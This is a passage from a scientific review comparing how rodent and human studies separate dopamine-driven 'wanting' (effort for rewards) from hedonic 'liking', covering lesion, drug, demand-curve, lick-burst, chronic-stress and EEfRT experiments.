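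Tetrabenazine and haloperidol also reduced pressing in other experiments, but did not always increase chow intake. *The Novel Atypical Dopamine Uptake Inhibitor (S)-CE-123* reports that 1.0 mg/kg of tetrabenazine made eight rats press less and eat more chow when pellets required five presses. *Comparison of acute treatment with delayed-onset versus rapid-acting antidepressants* reports the same two effects for tetrabenazine, but haloperidol reduced pressing without affecting chow intake. In *Inhibition of Catechol-O-methyltransferase Does Not Alter Effort-Related Choice Behavior*, 16 mice on haloperidol earned less strawberry milk, but the researchers found a significant rise in chow intake only when they compared each mouse with its own earlier sessions. An increase in chow intake is therefore good evidence of a low-effort bias, but its absence isn't strong evidence against one. The more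 dependable sign is that chow intake does not fall along with pressing.

Mice need more tetrabenazine than rats. *Sex and age differences in mice models of effort-based decision-making* used 8 mg/kg because earlier work had found that dose most effective in mice. At the same dose, 13 mice in *Energizing effects of bupropion on effortful behaviors in mice* spent less time in a running wheel and more time eating free sucrose pellets, so they had evidently not lost interest in sugar. But mice also find running rewarding, so the drug may have made the wheel less attractive rather than making effort more of a deterrent.

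In the 2014 study, Randall and colleagues reversed the effect of tetrabenazine with the antidepressant bupropion and with MSX-3, which blocks a receptor that counteracts dopamine. Among the four high-pressing rats in the MSX-3 experiment, tetrabenazine cut presses from 1,961 to 410, and adding 2 mg/kg of MSX-3 brought them back to 1,588. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* (Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that drugs acting on serotonin or norepinephrine did not reverse the bias. This points to dopamine as the cause, but it does not settle whether dopamine changes how much effort deters the animal or how much value the animal expects from the food. The paper notes that some researchers favor the second view.

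### Ruling out other explanations: mice with a 22q11.2 deletion

A low breakpoint is most convincing when the same animals behave normally on tasks that require less work. *Schizophrenia-associated 22q11.2 deletion elevates striatal acetylcholine and disrupts thalamostriatal projections* (Patton, Teubner and colleagues, 2025) studied mice missing one copy of a group of genes. People with the matching deletion on chromosome 22 have a much higher risk of schizophrenia, which often reduces motivation.

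The mice pressed a lever for sweetened condensed milk. Each reward required one more press than the last on one schedule (1, 2, 3, 4) and four more on the other (4, 8, 12, 16). The deletion mice made 33% fewer presses than normal littermates on the first schedule and 46% fewer on the second. Total presses on such schedules grow roughly with the square of the number of rewards, so the deletion mice would have earned only about 18% and 27% fewer rewards.

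Patton and colleagues then tested several other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result in the deletion mice |
|---|---|---|
| They had not learned the task | Days of training needed | No significant difference |
| They cared less for the milk | Free milk for an hour; free choice of milk or chow | Normal intake and preference |
| They could not press properly | One press per reward, with free chow nearby; a varying price that averaged ten presses | Normal pressing in both |
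| They were less active | Movement in an open arena | No gross difference |

The deficit appeared only when the number of responses required for each reward kept rising, so the mice were probably not clumsy, slow to learn or indifferent to the milk. But Patton and colleagues go too far in concluding that the mice do not show anhedonia toward the milk. Free intake and preference can stay normal after some loss of "liking", and nobody scored the animals' reactions to the taste. Lower tolerance of delay might also explain the deficit, since the rewards came further and further apart.

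Patton and colleagues traced part of the cause to the dorsomedial striatum, where overactive neurons released too much of the messenger acetylcholine and weakened signals arriving from the thalamus. When they weakened the same signals in normal mice, presses fell by 22% on the first schedule and 19% on the second. But correcting the signals in the deletion mice, quieting the overactive neurons, or doing both did not restore normal pressing. Their recordings from the accumbens showed no abnormality, so we can't assume that an animal with a low breakpoint has a dopamine fault there.

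Which group of mice was more impaired also depended on the task. The deletion mice had the larger deficit on the steeper progressive-ratio schedule, yet they behaved normally when milk required one press and chow was freely available. The normal mice with weakened thalamic signals had a smaller progressive-ratio deficit, but in the choice task they pressed less for milk and ate more chow. An experimenter who ran only one of these tests could have missed a deficit or ranked the animals wrongly.

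### Individual differences in working for sucrose

Arias-Sandoval, Carratalá-Ros and colleagues (2025), in *Willingness to work for sucrose*, looked at how an easier option changes how much healthy male mice will work. The mice had as much chow as they wanted in their home cages. They learned to press a lever eight times for a short drink of 10% sucrose. Half of them then got a second bottle in the chamber, with a weaker solution they could drink without pressing the lever.

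A free 1% solution did not significantly reduce the mice's pressing, but a free 3% solution did. The mice drank about the same amount of each, so the 3% solution seems to have been a better substitute for the 10% solution. When both 10% and 3% were free, they drank more of the 10%. The mice that pressed less therefore still preferred the 10% solution, but not always enough to press eight times for it.

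The researchers next doubled the number of presses required for each reward after every three rewards. Mice without a free bottle pressed more than before, which kept their sucrose intake roughly constant. Mice with a free bottle did not press more, and they reached lower press requirements.

Having a choice may also have made individual mice less predictable. Without the free bottle, mice that earned more sucrose on the fixed-ratio schedule also tended to earn more on the progressive-ratio schedule (r = 0.77). With the free bottle, the correlation was weak (r = 0.13). Arias-Sandoval and colleagues suggest that a mouse with another source of sugar has less need to regulate its intake by working. This is reasonable, but with 11 mice in each group, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance (p is about 0.08 by a standard test).

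Individual differences in pressing are more than noise. In the 2012 experiments, rats that pressed a lot had more of a chemical marker of dopamine signalling in the core of the accumbens than rats that pressed little. This is only a correlation, and the pressing itself might have raised the marker. A low score can also fall within the normal range. In the tetrabenazine study, the low-pressing rats averaged 82 presses when healthy, fewer than the high-pressing rats made on the highest dose. An animal's own earlier score is therefore a much better baseline than a group average.

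### Demand curves

A demand curve shows how much of a reward an animal obtains at each of several prices, where the price is the number of lever presses required per reward. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes the curve's usual shape. At low prices, a rat responds to an increase by pressing more, so its consumption falls only slightly. Above a certain price, called P_max, it no longer makes up for increases, and its consumption drops quickly.

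Researchers commonly fit the curve with an equation by Hursh and Silberberg:

$$\log_{10} Q = \log_{10} Q_0 + k\left(e^{-\alpha Q_0 C} - 1\right)$$

*Q* is the amount obtained at price *C*, and *k* sets the range of consumption. Q₀ is the amount the animal would take at a price of zero, and α measures how sensitive consumption is to price. Fitting the equation gives separate estimates of Q₀ and α, which a single breakpoint cannot provide.

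Here are three invented rats, with *k* set to 2:

| Rat | Q₀ | α | Pellets at 1 press each | Pellets at 10 presses each | Pellets at 32 presses each | P_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | 0.0001 | 96 | 65 | 28 | 29 |
| Takes less when food is free | 50 | 0.0001 | 49 | 40 | 25 | 58 |
| More sensitive to price | 100 | 0.0003 | 87 | 30 | 6 | 10 |

Testing only at 32 presses per pellet would make the second rat look almost normal, and testing only at 1 press would do the same for the third. The second rat also has a higher P_max than the healthy one. It would take fewer pellets if they were free, so it can keep earning that number when each one takes more presses.

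The order in which effort requirements are presented matters because animals become more tired and full during a session. In *Dynamic overrepresentation of accumbal cues in food- and opioid-seeking rats*, the required effort rose every 10 minutes during a 50-minute session, so the rats faced the highest requirements when they were fullest and most tired. *Brain insulin signaling restores deficits in striatal dopamine release* started at 100 presses and went down to 1, and tested the mice both fed and fasted. With this descending order, fatigue and fullness would have their greatest effect at the low requirements, where they could reduce Q₀ instead.

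Demand curves can also measure motivation for things other than food. Kahnau and colleagues describe an experiment by Sherwin in which mice pressed a switch to enter a running wheel or a set of tunnels. As more presses were required, the mice visited the tunnels less but used the wheel just as often. Animal welfare researchers treat a reward that an animal keeps working for as closer to a necessity, and one that it soon gives up as closer to a luxury. Kahnau and colleagues warn that this works only if the animal has properly learned how to get the reward, and that the result depends on the available alternatives. In *Sex differences in the social motivation of rats*, the reward was contact with another rat, which a taste test could not assess.

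The demand curve separates how much an animal takes when a reward requires almost no work (Q₀) from how quickly it gives the reward up as the required work increases (α), but the two don't reliably correspond to "liking" and "wanting". According to the study of social motivation, Q₀ may represent a "hedonic set-point", and the study of food- and opioid-seeking rats used a demand curve to test whether extra work reflected a stronger hedonic response. However, Q₀ is an estimate of consumption, which is a poor guide to "liking". Opioid injections in much of the accumbens shell made rats eat far more without increasing their hedonic reactions. A large body, an empty stomach or a strong pull toward food could also raise Q₀.

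### Why a loss of "liking" can reduce effort

How far an animal gets on any of these tasks depends on the value it expects from the reward, how much the work deters it, and how vigorously it responds. Suppose a rat on the Richardson and Roberts schedule accepts a requirement only if the pull of the pellet is greater than the number of presses times the deterrent effect of each press. With a pull of 110 and a deterrent effect of 1, it completes the 95-press requirement and refuses the next one, which is 118. Either halving the pull to 55 or doubling the deterrent effect to 2 would make it stop after the 50-press requirement.

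Slower pressing can also lower the breakpoint, even when both keep their original values. In a 30-minute session, ignoring time spent eating, a rat that presses every 4 seconds makes 450 presses, just enough to complete the 95-press requirement. A rat that presses every 8 seconds makes 225, and the last requirement it completes is again 50. The slower rat and the rats in the two earlier examples all earn 12 pellets and have the same breakpoint, although only the rat in the first example has lost any of its attraction to the food.

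A loss of "liking" can lower the breakpoint even if the mechanism of "wanting" works normally. A rat works for a pellet partly because of what earlier pellets were like. If sugar stops tasting good, each pellet is worse than the rat expected, so it may come to expect less from the next one and stop working sooner.

The timing of a drop in pressing offers a clue to its cause. A drug that makes work more of a deterrent should reduce pressing in the first session, while the effect of a loss of taste should grow as the rat eats more of the food. This clue is unreliable because fatigue and new learning can also build up over several sessions, and the food's value may never fall very far if it still nourishes the rat. Finding out whether a rat with a low breakpoint still "likes" sugar requires a separate measure, such as putting some in its mouth and scoring its reactions.

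## Experiments that change one component and leave the other

Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the forebrain regions most closely tied to reward in rats, which then would not work for food or even eat it. They put sugar into the rats' mouths and observed their reactions. The rats should have made few hedonic reactions to the sugar if dopamine produces pleasure, but should have reacted normally if it produces only "wanting".

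Their 1989 experiment had already supported the second answer, but the rats may not have lost enough dopamine to make the result conclusive. They had lost an average of 85% of the dopamine in the neostriatum (the dorsal striatum), and some researchers held that the full effects appear only when more than 90% or 95% is gone. Nobody had measured dopamine in the accumbens, where more had probably survived. In 1998 Berridge and Robinson reported three new experiments designed to settle the question.

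### Rats that had stopped eating

The dopamine fibers that supply the neostriatum and the accumbens run close together through the lateral hypothalamus. Berridge and Robinson injected the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine into both sides of this region in 28 rats. They first gave the rats drugs to protect fibers that carry norepinephrine, a related messenger. Ten control rats had the same operation with a harmless solution.

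The lesioned rats always had soft cereal and chow in their cages. Most ignored both, and the experimenters kept them alive on sweetened milk fed through a stomach tube. Two rats died in the first week and four began to eat. Another ten resumed eating before the first experiment ended. Berridge and Robinson analyzed only the 12 that never ate, to test whether "liking" survives without "wanting". If this selection had any effect, it probably worked against their hypothesis, since a rat that no longer enjoyed food would be less likely to start eating again.

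After the tests, they measured how much dopamine each brain had lost compared with the controls. The 12 rats include the eight in the second row below, and those eight include the three in the last row.

| Lesioned rats | Number | Dopamine lost from the neostriatum | Dopamine lost from the accumbens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that never ate | 12 | 90% | 74% |
| Over 98% lost from the neostriatum | 8 | 98.8% | 85% |
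| Over 99% lost from both regions | 3 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Testing began eight days after surgery. Each rat tasted one solution a day: about 10% sucrose, about 34% sucrose, or quinine. The 12 lesioned rats made about as many hedonic reactions to sucrose as the controls, and both groups reacted more to the stronger solution. The lesioned rats' mix of tongue protrusions and paw licks was also normal. Quinine produced mainly aversive reactions, equally often in both groups.

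The smaller groups gave similar results. The three most depleted rats made slightly more aversive reactions to the weaker sucrose than the controls did (3.0 against 1.4), but none to the stronger one. The group of eight made more hedonic reactions than the controls (5.9 against 3.3). That increase may not be real, because the three most depleted rats did not show it and the main analysis has 40 degrees of freedom for at most 22 rats, so repeated tests of one rat were evidently counted as if they came from different rats. This makes small differences look more reliable than they are, but it would also have made a loss of "liking" easier to detect, so it is no reason to suspect a hidden loss.

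The small number of rats is a bigger problem, especially for the accumbens. The claim that "liking" survives without accumbens dopamine depends on only three of the eight rats in the group, because the other five still had almost a quarter of theirs. When the three rats tasted sucrose again in a later experiment, they averaged 4.65 hedonic reactions with a standard error of 3.2, so the test could have missed a large drop. Their results show that hedonic reactions are possible with about 1% of normal dopamine, but not that losing the rest has no effect.

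The lesioned rats could evidently still make the movements, and the test can detect a loss of "liking". Berridge and Robinson point to rats that also stopped eating after the sensory nerves from their upper and lower jaws were cut. Those rats showed fewer hedonic reactions to sucrose, but their aversive reactions stayed the same. Damage to the ventral pallidum even makes rats react to sugar with aversion. Unlike these injuries, dopamine loss stops rats from eating without changing their taste reactions.

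### Jane Stewart's objection

Normal reactions to sugar would be weak evidence that the rat still "liked" it if the brainstem were producing them by itself. Jane Stewart suggested to Berridge and Robinson that the lesion might have disconnected the reactions from the forebrain. The forebrain might no longer generate pleasure in response to sugar, but its signals might not reach the brainstem, which would go on producing licks and gapes as reflexes.

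This objection can be tested. Decerebrate rats, whose brainstems are physically disconnected from the forebrain, keep accepting a taste even after it has repeatedly been followed by illness. If the dopamine lesion had a similar effect, the lesioned rats should also keep accepting the taste after such training.

Berridge and Robinson tested this with eight of the lesioned rats, which had still not eaten 20 days after surgery, and seven controls. They used a taste that was new to all the rats, a mixture of saccharin and Polycose, a carbohydrate that rats like. They gave each rat the mixture by mouth for one minute, then injected it with lithium chloride, which made it ill. They did this three times, two days apart, and gave the rats the mixture once more two days after the last injection.

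At first, both groups made many hedonic reactions to the mixture. After the pairings, hedonic reactions fell and aversive reactions rose sharply, by about as much in the lesioned rats as in the controls. Of the three most depleted rats, two stopped making hedonic reactions and the third made as many as before, so the fall for this group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). All three made more aversive reactions.

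This result is a good answer to Stewart. The forebrain could still change mouth movements, so it is hard to maintain that the earlier reactions to sucrose were reflexes it could not alter. The result also shows that rats can learn a taste's consequences with very little dopamine, which is a problem for any theory that all reward learning depends on dopamine.

A narrower version of the objection remains, because the experiment showed that the forebrain could make a taste worse but not that it could make one better. The lesion might have damaged only the second ability. Berridge and Robinson think this unlikely, but they acknowledge that they did not test whether the rats could learn to "like" a taste more. Researchers could test for the ability by making such rats short of sodium and checking whether they began to show hedonic reactions to strong salt, as healthy rats short of sodium do.

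The third experiment tested whether a drug could increase hedonic reactions. Diazepam, a benzodiazepine sedative, makes healthy rats show more hedonic reactions to sweet tastes. Berridge and Robinson first gave it to seven of the lesioned rats and five controls on four consecutive days, to reduce its sedative effect. They then tested each rat with 10% sucrose, once after diazepam and once after saline. Diazepam increased hedonic reactions by a similar amount in both groups. The three most depleted rats showed 4.65 reactions after saline and 14.3 after diazepam, although with so few animals the difference was not significant.

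The diazepam result shows that the lesioned rats' reactions were not stuck at a fixed level. It adds less to the answer to Stewart, because benzodiazepines seem to increase "liking" by acting in the brainstem, as Berridge and Robinson themselves note. A disconnected brainstem might have responded in the same way. The three experiments are also not independent, because the same three severely depleted rats took part in all of them.

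### More "wanting" without more "liking"

If dopamine is needed for "wanting" but not for "liking", adding dopamine should make animals pursue food more without making them show more hedonic reactions to it. Berridge and Valenstein found an early sign of this when they stimulated the hypothalamus in rats. The rats ate far more but didn't show more hedonic reactions to sucrose.

Berridge and Robinson contrast this with other ways of making rats eat. Natural hunger, a need for salt, opioids and benzodiazepines can all increase both eating and hedonic reactions, so the test could have detected an increase in those reactions. They propose that the electrode activates the dopamine system but bypasses the circuits for "liking". But the current also affects many other systems in the area, so this experiment alone can't show that dopamine was responsible.

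In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mice with a mutation that left them only 10% of the normal amount of the dopamine transporter, the protein that takes dopamine back into neurons after its release. As a result, the mice had 70% more dopamine in the gaps between neurons. They ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway that led to a sweet reward, they left the start box sooner, paused less often, were harder to distract and took a more direct route. But they made no more hedonic reactions to the taste of sucrose than ordinary mice did.

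General restlessness could explain why the mutant mice ran faster, but it would not be expected to make them take a more direct route or resist distractions. Learning is harder to rule out, because the mutant mice also needed fewer trials to learn the task, so part of their advantage may have come from knowing better what to do. Lifelong adaptation is also possible, as in Beeler and colleagues' high-dopamine mice, and might have kept "liking" at a normal level.

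Terry Robinson and Berridge report that stimulating the dopamine system in rats made them pursue or consume more food without increasing their "liking" reactions. A lifelong adaptation can't explain this result, because the rats were ordinary.

The two components may not separate without a scientist's intervention. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that "wanting" normally goes along with a reward's value, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. The experiments above fit that description, since they used a toxin, an electrode and a mutation. They show that the two components can separate, but provide little evidence of how often this happens in healthy animals. Drug addiction may be an exception, as the paper acknowledges, and a brain emulation with faulty dopamine signals would presumably be another.

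The reverse case, an animal that has lost "liking" but still works for rewards, is much harder to find. Researchers can raise "liking" with little effect on eating, as they did with kappa opioid drugs in the accumbens hotspot. But the injuries that reduce hedonic reactions most, such as damage to the ventral pallidum or cutting the jaw's sensory nerves, also stop rats from eating. Those injuries may harm "wanting" too, or the rats may soon give up on food that has become unpleasant. The hypothalamic stimulation experiment comes closest to the reverse case, since the rats ate avidly even when sucrose drew more aversive reactions than usual.

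### Mice with extra dopamine receptors

Researchers have bred mice with too many D2 dopamine receptors in the striatum to imitate some features of schizophrenia, including low motivation. According to Rømer Thomsen and colleagues, Ward and colleagues found in 2012 that these mice were less willing to work for rewards but had normal "liking" reactions.

The pattern agrees with other tests of such mice. *Motivational disturbances in rodent models of neuropsychiatric disorders* reports that they do worse on a progressive-ratio schedule but have a normal preference for sucrose. *Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia and Dopaminergic Transmission* adds that they choose the better of two rewards when neither requires effort. This pattern is a low-effort bias. Ward's result is more direct evidence of intact "liking" than Patton and colleagues had for their 22q11.2 deletion mice, whose taste reactions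 nobody scored.

We can be less sure that the D2 mice had lost "wanting". They were also poor at judging when a reward was due, which could make pressing a lever less worthwhile. The review of negative symptoms attributes their choices to reduced sensitivity to the value of different actions. A mouse with that problem might find food just as attractive but fail to connect it with the actions needed to get it.

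Extra D2 receptors do not always reduce effort, either. Adult mice worked harder when researchers used a virus to add the receptors. In one such experiment, the virus targeted a particular class of neurons in the accumbens, whereas the original mice had extra receptors throughout the striatum from early in life. Because the two experiments differ in both place and timing, we can't tell from comparing them which difference reversed the effect. An unusual number of D2 receptors is therefore not enough to predict whether an animal will work more or less than normal.

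### Dopamine blockers and licking bursts

Some of the best evidence that dopamine does affect pleasure comes from rats drinking at a spout. A drinking rat licks about five to seven times a second, in bursts separated by pauses. Experimenters record each lick automatically, then calculate how many bursts there were and their average size. A rat might make 1,000 licks in 20 bursts of 50 or in 50 bursts of 20.

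D'Aquila (2024), in *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, explains that burst size increases with the concentration of sugar, while the number of bursts also depends on signals from the gut. Rats take smaller bursts as a solution gets more bitter. Many researchers therefore treat burst size as a measure of how good a solution tastes. Unlike taste reactivity tests, measuring bursts does not require surgery or a person to score video.

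It does require a rule for when one burst ends and the next begins. D'Aquila's laboratory starts a new burst after a pause of more than 400 milliseconds, and others use 500 milliseconds or one second. The choice seems to matter little within this range, since one group analyzed the same data with the 400-millisecond and one-second rules and found negligible differences.

Drugs that block D2-type receptors make bursts smaller. Schneider and colleagues found that one of them, raclopride, affected burst size much as diluting the sucrose did. We would expect this if the drug made sugar taste less good, and it conflicts with the finding that rats with blocked or depleted dopamine have normal taste reactions.

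D'Aquila's own experiments strengthen the challenge. A drug that blocks D1-type receptors reduced the number of bursts from the beginning of the session but not their size, as if the rats were less inclined to start drinking. On raclopride, the rats took their first lick as promptly as usual, and the number of bursts changed only after a few minutes of drinking. It rose at low doses, perhaps to compensate for the smaller bursts, and fell at high doses. Wise's rats on pimozide had likewise begun pressing normally and then given up. D'Aquila infers that D1-type receptors help to activate drinking, while D2-type receptors help the rat to evaluate what it has just tasted.

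Castro and colleagues reply that licking at a spout is voluntary, so burst size may depend on "wanting" as well as "liking". They argue that this is why blocking or destroying dopamine shortens bursts without changing a rat's reactions to sugar put into its mouth. The resemblance between raclopride and diluted sucrose is consistent with their view. Weaker sugar is also less attractive, so both could shorten bursts by reducing the rat's motivation to keep drinking.

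*Disruptions in effort-based decision-making and consummatory behavior* provides some support by testing how another D2 blocker, eticlopride, affects both effort and drinking. The animals could press one lever for a poorer reward or work harder and harder at another for 20% sucrose. A low dose infused into the brain shifted their choices away from the sucrose, and a higher dose made them more likely to choose neither. Eticlopride also made animals drink less sucrose, and their licking patterns suggested that this was partly because they were less motivated to drink.

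This reply explains the smaller bursts better than it explains the delay. If raclopride had only reduced "wanting", the rats should have been slower to start. One possible explanation is Berridge's idea, which D'Aquila discusses, that each contact with a reward renews, or "reboosts", the pull of the cues that go with it. A rat on raclopride could then start drinking because the cues still had their pull from earlier days, find that the sugar tasted as good as ever, and still lose interest because the taste no longer renewed that pull. D'Aquila points out that dopamine would still play a part in how the brain evaluates a reward once the animal has tasted it.

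D'Aquila also urges some caution about these results. Nearly all the detailed studies of how the number of bursts changes over a session come from one laboratory. The drugs can act on dopamine receptors in the gut as well as the brain, and gut signals affect how often a rat starts a burst. The late change in burst number also did not appear when rats drank water.

Another proposal is to measure both components with the sucrose preference test. *Dissociation of wanting and liking in the sucrose preference test*, which studied rats with extra dopamine transporter and therefore less dopamine, suggests using the share of sucrose in what a rat drinks to measure "liking" and the total amount of sucrose to measure "wanting". However, Verharen and colleagues found that the share also depends on learning, and it probably depends on "wanting" too.

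### Does pleasure fade under pimozide?

Most of the tests in which rats on dopamine blockers showed normal taste reactions used short infusions, but Wise's hypothesis was about what happens as an animal gains experience of a reward on the drug. Sugar might taste good at first and then lose its appeal within minutes. Linda Parker and colleagues seemed to find this in taste reactivity studies, where pimozide gradually reduced hedonic reactions and increased aversive ones when the taste continued for more than a few minutes.

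Peciña and others then re-examined the question in a collaborative study and could not replicate the crucial evidence for a loss of pleasure. In 1998, Berridge and Robinson wrote that all the laboratories that had studied these drugs with taste reactivity agreed that the drugs do not shift reactions from hedonic to aversive. They attributed the drugs' remaining effects to a general reduction in responsiveness.

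Counting hedonic and aversive reactions separately helps distinguish a loss of "liking" from general sluggishness. A drug that makes a rat sluggish should reduce both its tongue protrusions to sugar and its gapes at quinine, whereas a loss of "liking" should reduce the tongue protrusions but leave the gapes unchanged or increase them. An experimenter who gave only sugar and counted only hedonic reactions could easily mistake a sluggish rat for one that had stopped enjoying sugar.

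The lesioned rats had been without most of their dopamine for more than a week before they first tasted sucrose, and for about four weeks by the time of the diazepam experiment. If sugar needed dopamine to keep its appeal, the loss of appeal should probably have appeared by then. But each infusion lasted only a minute, so the experiments could not reveal a loss of pleasure that develops over a long meal. Rats' reactions to sugar may also miss something that people would report. *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour* found that seven days on a D2/D3 blocker impaired both motivation and hedonic experience in healthy volunteers.

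### Which component does chronic stress impair?

In the most common rodent model of depression, experimenters expose rats or mice to unpredictable mild stressors for several weeks and then check whether they drink less sugar water. This and the other standard models don't target dopamine or any other single system. Knowing which component the animals have lost would be most useful in these models, because researchers use them to study depression.

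The fall in drinking is less consistent than its wide use suggests. *Social defeat-induced anhedonia* reports that stress decreased sucrose drinking or preference in some studies, increased it in others and had no effect in the rest. The result varies with the animals' strain and sex, the type and duration of stress, how much food is available and how sweet the solution is. The clearest changes usually appear during the stress or just afterward and disappear quickly once it stops.

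In some experiments, weight loss or hunger may explain the result better than anhedonia. *Sucrose consumption as an hedonic measure following chronic unpredictable mild stress* describes rats that lived with mild stressors for eight weeks. After three weeks they were drinking less of a 0.9% sucrose solution than unstressed rats. They also weighed less, and when the researchers corrected for body weight, the difference in drinking was no longer significant. Young rats, which were light because of their age, drank about as much as the stressed rats.

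*Chronic mild stress and sucrose consumption* separated the effect of food deprivation, which some stress protocols include, from that of the other stressors. One group of rats went through the full six-week protocol, a second had only the food deprivation, a third had all the stressors except food deprivation, and a fourth had no stress. Sucrose drinking and body weight fell only in the two groups deprived of food, so in this experiment the other stressors did not reduce drinking by themselves.

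These two experiments don't explain every effect of stress. For example, Verharen and colleagues inferred that stressed male mice valued sugar less, but they based this on the mice's choices, which can't show whether the mice had lost liking or wanting.

*Wistar Kyoto Rats Display Anhedonia In Consumption* studied a strain of rats that some researchers use as a model of depression. These rats licked sucrose in much smaller bursts than ordinary Wistar rats, though their burst size still varied somewhat with concentration. In a second task, rats learn that a weak 4% solution comes before a much sweeter 32% one, and they normally drink less of the first while they wait for the second. The Wistar Kyoto rats still did this to some extent. These results would fit a loss of "liking" with some anticipation preserved, the opposite of what dopamine loss does. But small bursts could also reflect weak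 "wanting", for the reasons Castro and colleagues give, and drinking less of one solution because a better one is coming is different from working for the better one.

Measuring how stressed animals react to sugar in the mouth and how hard the same animals will work for it would be much more informative. Researchers have rarely, if ever, combined the two measurements in a chronic-stress experiment. One reason may be that a tube in the cheek works for only a limited time, while a stress protocol can last for months. Experimenters could implant the tubes near the end of the protocol, although the surgery would itself be stressful. *Dysregulation of Hedonic Processing in Chronic Pain* describes the use of taste reactivity in research on chronic pain, so long-lasting conditions don't rule it out.

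The evidence therefore does not yet settle whether the standard depression models impair "liking", "wanting" or both. The answer may also differ by sex or type of stress.

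## Pleasure and effort measured in people

People, unlike rats, can report whether sugar still tastes good, so researchers can compare what people say about a reward with how their faces react to it and how hard they will work for it. If hedonic reactions track felt pleasure, a drug that weakens people's facial reactions to a treat should also lower their ratings of it.

### A dopamine blocker and an opioid blocker

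*Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020) tested this in 131 healthy volunteers. Of these, 42 received amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 dopamine receptors; 44 received naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors; and 45 received a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had received what.

The rewards were sweet milk with different amounts of chocolate flavor, and gentle strokes on the forearm at different speeds. Each volunteer first ranked three of the milks and three of the stroking speeds. On every trial, a screen showed the volunteer's first or second choice, and the volunteer rated how much they wanted it. They then squeezed a grip sensor. The closer they came to their maximum force, the better their chance of getting the reward shown instead of their least favorite. Afterward they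 rated how much they liked what they got. Electrodes on the face recorded activity in one muscle used for frowning and another for smiling.

| Measure | Placebo | Amisulpride | Naltrexone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for food (100 = own maximum) | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Effort for touch (100 = own maximum) | 76.1 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Frowning-muscle activity before food | 110 | 119 | 120 |
| Slope of smiling against rated liking | +5.7 | +0.6 | −7.9 |

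Both drugs made people work less for food and frown more while expecting it. Neither drug clearly changed how hard they worked for touch, so results for food may not hold for other rewards. When the reward arrived, people on the placebo smiled more the more they liked it, while people on naltrexone smiled less. This agrees with the rat experiments, in which opioid signals affected both "wanting" and "liking" and dopamine affected mainly "wanting".

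However, the difference in smiling among the three groups was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.09), although a Bayesian analysis supported a difference between naltrexone and placebo. The slope for amisulpride was more than a third of the way from the placebo slope to the naltrexone slope, and it did not differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the dopamine blocker left smiling unchanged. The amisulpride dose was also near the bottom of the range that reduces dopamine signalling, and lower doses can increase it.

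Neither drug significantly changed the ratings of wanting or liking. People on amisulpride rated their wanting about a point higher than people on placebo did (95% interval −0.03 to 2.07), although they squeezed less for the food.

Naltrexone seems to have changed people's smiles without changing the pleasure they reported. Perhaps it weakened a hedonic reaction that contributes little to felt pleasure, or affected only facial expression. The ratings may also have missed a change in pleasure, since the volunteers had already ranked the rewards and could have answered partly from memory. Hedonic experience did decline in the experiment where volunteers took a D2/D3 blocker for seven days, so one dose may be too little to change what people report. Until researchers know which explanation is right, a drop in a rat's hedonic reactions is uncertain evidence that sugar feels less pleasant to it.

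### The Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task

Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, adapted the rodent effort-choice task for people. In their Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task (EEfRT), a person repeatedly chooses between two jobs:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 30 | 100 |
| Finger | Index finger of the dominant hand | Little finger of the other hand |
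| Time allowed | 7 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Possible prize | $1.00 | $1.24 to $4.30 |

Before each choice, the screen shows the chance that completing the task will win the prize. This chance is 12%, 50% or 88%, and it is the same for both tasks. If the hard task offers $4, choosing it raises the expected prize by $2.64 at 88%, but by only $0.36 at 12%. The person has five seconds to make each choice, and the game lasts 20 minutes. At the end, the experimenter pays out the prizes from two winning trials picked at random.

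Treadway and colleagues tested 61 people, who also filled in questionnaires about how much they enjoy physical and social pleasures. Those with higher anhedonia scores chose the hard task less often. In the main model, a person one standard deviation higher in anhedonia had about 16% lower odds of choosing it. Everyone completed at least 96% of their trials, so weakness or exhaustion probably didn't cause the difference.

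Animal work suggested that dopamine release in the accumbens is greatest when a reward is large and uncertain, so Treadway and colleagues expected anhedonia to matter most on such trials. When the hard task offered more than $3.50, anhedonia predicted choices at a 50% chance of winning, but not significantly at 12% or 88%. On those 50% trials, the same difference in anhedonia was associated with about 47% lower odds of choosing the hard task.

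It is less clear which odds matter when the prizes are smaller. In simple correlations, the main anhedonia score was related to choices only at 50% odds, but in a trial-by-trial model that included every prize, the relationship was strongest at 12%. *Diminished general and sexual hedonic capacity in schizophrenia* uses only the 12% trials, on the grounds that they are specifically related to anhedonia. Researchers who can choose among three conditions have three chances to find a correlation, so they should choose the condition before they see the data.

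Later studies support the general link. In *When effort pays off*, Gallagher, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested 101 people with mild to severe depressive symptoms. Those who reported a greater recent loss of interest and pleasure chose the harder option less often. In 2012 Treadway and other colleagues compared people with current depression with healthy volunteers. The depressed group chose the hard task less often, and the size and probability of the prize had less influence on their choices. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* (Sabherwal, Peña and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody has validated the task in depressed patients, but several groups have found the same reluctance in them. Results for people who have recovered from depression are mixed.

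### How sweet tastes seem to depressed people

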